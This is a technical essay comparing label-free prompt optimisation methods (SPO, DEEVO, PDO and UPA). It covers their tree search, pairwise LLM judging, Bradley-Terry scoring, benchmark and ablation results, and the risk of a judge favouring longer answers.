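*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SPO, a program that keeps only one prompt at a time. In each of ten rounds, SPO gives a language model the current prompt and the answers that prompt produced to three questions, and the model writes a new version. A judge compares the two prompts' answers four times in random order, and the winning prompt becomes the current one. This costs about 15 cents per task, compared with $2.71 to $13.14 for the methods in the same experiment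 that use labels. But SPO never returns to a prompt it has dropped, so a wrong verdict can lose a better prompt for good.

*Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes DEEVO, a program that keeps a population of ten prompts. DEEVO pairs the prompts at random, has two copies of a language model debate which prompt's answer is better, and updates the prompts' Elo ratings after the verdict. It then combines the strengths of each pair into a new prompt. On customer service conversations, DEEVO reached 83.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.3 per cent for SPO. When a single verdict replaced the debate, DEEVO's accuracy fell to 74.1 per cent.

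The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Their correlation with correct predictions was at most 0.156, so they accounted for at most about 2 per cent of the variation. This is partly because every new prompt starts with a rating of 1000, whatever the quality of its parents, and five generations leave little time for that rating to change.

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, treat choosing among 20 or 50 prompts as a dueling bandit problem. For each pair, their program PDO draws a random win probability from the range that the results so far make plausible. It picks a prompt that beats the most rivals in these draws, then pairs it with the strongest rival that it hasn't clearly beaten yet. From time to time it replaces the weakest prompts with variations on the best ones. This rule found slightly better prompts than RUCB in all 12 comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.08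 on a five-point scale. Wu and colleagues suspect that when few duels are allowed, RUCB uses too many of them to separate prompts that are nearly equal.

They also measured how often the judge picks the right answer when two prompts lead to different ones:

| Judge | Recognising shapes | Tracking seven objects | Working out who is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 59% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 98% | 99% |

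The Llama judge was about as accurate as a coin toss on the shapes task, and the prompts PDO chose with it reached 59.8 per cent accuracy. Using labels to choose from the same candidates raised accuracy to 71.2 per cent. On the puzzles about liars, labels raised it only from 94.2 to 97.9 per cent. How much accuracy a program loses without labels therefore depends on whether its judge can do the task.

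### How UPA searches

Peng and colleagues combine a tree like PromptAgent's with comparisons that need no labels. Their program, UPA, starts from the prompt "Let's think step by step" and adds one prompt to the tree in each of 100 rounds.

1. **Selection.** The program walks down from the root and stops at the first node with fewer than three children. At nodes that already have three, it moves to the child with the highest index.
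2. **Expansion.** The model answers five sample questions with the selected prompt. GPT-4o reads the answers and writes one improved prompt, which becomes a new child.
3. **Comparison.** The model answers another five questions with both the parent and the child. GPT-4o-mini judges each pair of answers, and the child's average result is its reward.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program adds this reward to the total of every node on the path to the root.

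The index of child $v$ of node $u$ is

$$Q(v) + 0.1\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}} - 0.2\,D(v)$$

The first two terms are the average reward and the usual exploration bonus, whose constant is about a fourteenth of UCB1's. $D(v)$ measures how similar the prompt is in meaning to its siblings, so that the search avoids using its budget on near-copies.

Language models often favour the answer they read first, so the judge sees each pair in both orders. It rates them from 5, if the first answer is much better, through 3 for a tie, to 1, if the second is much better. If $s_1$ is the rating with the child's answer first and $s_2$ the rating with the parent's answer first, the child's result is

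$$y = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{s_1 + (6 - s_2)}{2} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the judge rates the first answer slightly better, a 4, in both orders. The second rating becomes 2 from the child's side, so the average is 3 and the result is 0.5, a tie. Swapping the order removes a preference for the first position, but not a preference for long or confident answers, because the judge favours those in either order.

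The five ratings are ordinal, but the formula spaces them equally. A child that is slightly better on every question gets a win rate of 0.75, the same as one that is much better on half the questions and ties on the rest. UPA avoids absolute rewards for prompts, but it still depends on the numbers chosen to represent the strength of a preference.

### Why UPA has no long simulations

In Go, a simulation runs to the end of the game because the rules determine a winner there. A search over prompts has no such end point, since a model can answer questions with any prompt in the tree, and the tenth rewrite is no easier to judge than the first.

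PromptAgent's simulations can be informative because each rewrite gets its own accuracy score. In UPA, five further rewrites would produce only five more comparisons between a parent and its child, none of which would show how the first new prompt compares with prompts in other branches. Peng and colleagues add that these comparisons would use up the budget and increase the uncertainty, so UPA stops after comparing the new prompt with its parent.

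### Why the backed-up rewards are not values

A child's reward depends on how good its parent is. Suppose we know the strengths of seven prompts in the Bradley-Terry model. The starting prompt has a strength of 0 and two children, A and B, each with two children of its own:

| Prompt | Strength | Win rate against its parent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| A's two children | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.69 |
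| B's two children | 1.6 | 0.69 |

UPA passes these win rates up the tree and averages them. A's branch gets (0.88 + 0.50 + 0.50)/3 = 0.63, and B's branch gets 0.69. Each branch has had three visits, so their bonuses are equal. Unless the similarity penalty makes up the difference, the program continues with B, even though every prompt in A's branch is better than every prompt in B's.

The win rates in the table are exact, so sampling error can't explain this. A's large improvement over the starting prompt counts only once. A's children tie with it, while B's children do better because their parent is much easier to beat. The average therefore measures how much rewriting has helped in a branch, not how good the prompts there are.

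This may still be useful for deciding where to rewrite next, since rewriting has stopped helping under A, but it is a poor basis for choosing the final prompt.

The program could compare every new prompt with the starting prompt instead, which would put all the results on one scale. The averages would then be 0.88 for A's branch and 0.78 for B's, which is the right order. But this works less well as the prompts improve. Prompts with strengths of 4 and 5 would beat the starting prompt 98 and 99 per cent of the time, a difference too small to detect with five questions. In a direct comparison, the stronger one would win 73 per cent of the time.

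When Peng and colleagues tried this, average accuracy fell from 69.3 to 65.9 per cent. Most new prompts easily beat the starting prompt, so their rewards were nearly the same and the exploration bonus determined most choices. The search then spread out almost evenly.

### Adding up the improvements

To compare prompts from different branches, UPA goes back to the individual comparisons after the search. In the Bradley-Terry model, differences in strength add up along a path, so a prompt's strength relative to the root is

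$$\theta_v - \theta_{\text{root}} = \sum_{\text{steps on the path}} \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the win rate of each prompt on the path against its parent. For B's children this gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and for A's children 2.0 + 0 = 2.0, as it should.

With only five questions per step, the estimates are very uncertain, and a child that wins all five would get an infinite strength. UPA therefore starts from the assumption that every win rate is equally likely and updates this with the results. For $w$ wins in $n$ comparisons, the expected log-odds and their variance are

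$$\mu = \psi(1+w) - \psi(1+n-w), \qquad \sigma^2 = \psi_1(1+w) + \psi_1(1+n-w)$$

Here $\psi$ and $\psi_1$ are the digamma and trigamma functions. For four wins in five, $\mu$ is ½ + ⅓ + ¼ ≈ 1.08, while the raw log-odds are 1.39. For five wins in five, $\mu$ is 2.28 instead of infinity.

The program adds up the means and variances along each path and gives each prompt a score equal to the total mean minus half the total standard deviation. A prompt with a lower total mean can therefore rank first. A child of the root that won four of its five comparisons has a total mean of 1.08 and a score of 0.62. A prompt reached through four successive rewrites that each won three of five has a higher total mean, 1.33, but a score of only 0.51, because its path contains four uncertain steps.

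If the five-question results in the two-branch example matched the true win rates, the scores would be 0.95 for A, 0.81 for A's children, 0.69 for B's children and 0.22 for B. Every node in A's branch would then rank above every node in B's.

The five prompts with the highest scores enter a tournament. The judge compares each pair on ten questions, again in both orders, and the program fits Bradley-Terry strengths to the results and picks the strongest prompt. This takes 200 verdicts, compared with 101,000 for a tournament among all 101 prompts in the tree.

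### Results on five benchmarks

Peng and colleagues tested the final prompts with GPT-4o-mini on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), exam mathematics, political statements that may be false (LIAR), sentences with ambiguous pronouns (WSC), and walking directions that may lead back to the start (Navigate).

| Method | GPQA | Mathematics | LIAR | WSC | Navigate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
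| Step-by-step prompt | 41.6 | 44.5 | 65.4 | 77.8 | 89.7 | 63.8 |
| PromptAgent (labels) | 41.3 | 41.4 | 64.1 | 82.7 | 95.7 | 65.0 |
| SPO | 41.8 | 45.3 | 66.9 | 81.1 | 96.3 | 66.3 |
| PDO | 43.6 | 47.7 | 67.9 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 67.5 |
| UPA | 45.5 | 52.1 | 68.2 | 82.7 | 98.0 | 69.3 |

UPA has the highest average and matches or beats the others on every task. Its lead over PDO is small, at about 11 of the 256 mathematics questions, four questions each on GPQA and Navigate, and one each on LIAR and WSC. With test sets of this size, each average has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

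The comparison with PromptAgent has a different problem, because it may mix two measures. Peng and colleagues took PromptAgent's results, and those of most other methods, from the SPO paper and describe all the figures as accuracy. But in that paper Xiang and colleagues reported F1, a related measure, for GPQA, LIAR and Navigate. Only the mathematics and WSC results clearly use the same measure, and UPA leads by 10.7 points on mathematics and ties on WSC.

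The results don't show that comparisons are better than labels either, because UPA and PromptAgent also differ in how they write, test and select prompts. PromptAgent improved on the step-by-step prompt by only 1.2 points here, much less than in its own paper, so it may suit these tasks less well.

Optimising a prompt with UPA cost $1.41 per task, about half as much as PromptAgent and ten times as much as SPO. More than half of the money went on having GPT-4o write new prompts, and only 4 per cent went on the final selection stage. SPO, which follows a single path, reached 65.2 per cent when the researchers gave it a similar budget to UPA's. That was no better than with its usual ten rounds, so following one path for longer evidently doesn't replace a wider search.

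### Which parts of UPA matter?

Peng and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time:

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.3% |
| Each pair judged in one order only | 68.5% |
| Verdicts without degrees of preference | 68.4% |
| No final tournament | 68.3% |
| No exploration bonus | 68.1% |
| Every prompt compared with the starting prompt | 65.9% |
| Final choice by highest backed-up value | 65.1% |
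| Final choice by highest win rate against the parent | 64.7% |

The first four changes each lowered the score by about 1 point, which could be chance. The losses in the last three rows are much larger. The last two changes affect only the final choice, so the search had found better prompts, but they couldn't be identified from its statistics.

The two-branch problem and luck are both likely reasons. If each of the 100 comparisons between parent and child were decided by five coin tosses, one per question, about three children would still win all five, and a program that picks the highest number would choose one of them. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but it shows that the summed log-odds are far more useful, since they reached 68.3 per cent even without the tournament.

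The tree's contribution is less clear. Wang and colleagues compared MCTS with simpler searches that generated the same number of prompts in the same way. But the comparisons of UPA with PDO and SPO change the judging and final selection as well as the search. A fairer test would compare UPA with a flat pool of 100 prompts, using the same judge and the same kind of tournament for both.

### Stronger models and open-ended questions

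The researchers then used the same prompts, without further optimisation, with three stronger models from 2025:

| Model answering the questions | No added prompt | PromptAgent | PDO | UPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 86.5% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.9% | 85.8% | 84.8% | 86.7% |

UPA still scores higher than PromptAgent, but by only 0.3 to 0.9 points. With GPT-5 and Claude, even leaving out the prompt lowers the score by less than 1.5 points. These models need less instruction, and GPT-5 has little room to improve on tasks such as Navigate, where it already gets nearly everything right.

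Open-ended questions are where a label-free method is most useful, because PromptAgent can't run there without some other source of reward. UPA optimised prompts for writing, roleplay and the humanities, using ten unlabelled questions for each. A language model then compared the answers with those from other methods. The table covers nine results per opponent, from three models and three kinds of question:

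| Opponent | Lowest win rate | Highest win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 55.0% | 85.0% | 67.8% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 52.5% | 64.2% | 58.7% |
| SPO | 50.8% | 70.0% | 57.4% |
| PDO | 51.7% | 66.7% | 56.4% |

All 36 win rates are above 50 per cent, so the advantage is probably real, at least by the judge's standards. But there were only ten test questions of each kind, so a win rate of 51 or 52 per cent is no evidence by itself.

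A bigger concern is that language models made the comparisons both during the search and in the final test. If the models in both stages favor long answers, the search will find prompts that produce them, and the test will count this as an improvement. UPA's prompt for the humanities tells the model to include several perspectives, examples and historical context. In a published sample about documentary films, this prompt produced a considerably longer answer than the question alone.

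Wu and colleagues checked PDO for this kind of circularity by having judges from other model families rescore its answers. PDO still beat SPO with every judge, by 0.09 to 0.20 points on a five-point scale. They also showed ten people 20 pairs of answers that the original judge had scored differently, and on average 87 per cent of the people agreed with the judge. This small sample suggests that a model's preferences can be a reasonable substitute for human ones on factual questions, though that may not be true of taste in stories.

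### How unsupervised is it?

UPA searches without ground truth, in the sense used here, because it writes, compares and selects prompts without labels. The researchers use labels only to measure accuracy on the test questions.

The search still relies indirectly on human judgement. OpenAI trained the judge, GPT-4o-mini, partly on people's ratings of answers, so it starts with a learned idea of a good answer. Labels may also have influenced the program's settings, because Peng and colleagues justify those settings by the resulting accuracy. Someone with a new task and no labels couldn't check whether the same settings work for it.

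When GPT-4o wrote the prompts, switching the judge to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised average accuracy by at most 0.1 points and increased the cost per task to $5.51 and $6.77, respectively. The choice of model to write the prompts mattered more, as accuracy fell to 66.5 per cent, below PDO's, when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. A cheap judge was therefore good enough for these five benchmarks, but PDO's results on shapes show that it isn't good enough for every task.

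UPA also adds the variances along a path, which is valid only if the errors at different steps are independent. A parent and child may share weaknesses, so an error in estimating one could recur in estimating the other. Peng and colleagues checked this in 15 finished trees by comparing each estimated improvement with the change in test accuracy. The errors at successive steps had a correlation of only 0.06.

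This check can't detect an error that is the same at every step, because the researchers standardised both measures first, which removes any constant difference. Suppose each rewrite makes answers slightly longer but no better, and the judge prefers the child 55 per cent of the time because of the extra length. Every step adds 0.2 to the estimated strength. After five rewrites, the estimate is too high by 1.0, enough to predict that the last prompt would beat the first 73 per cent of the time. More questions would reduce the uncertainty in the estimate but not this error, and the final tournament wouldn't correct it because the same judge decides those comparisons.
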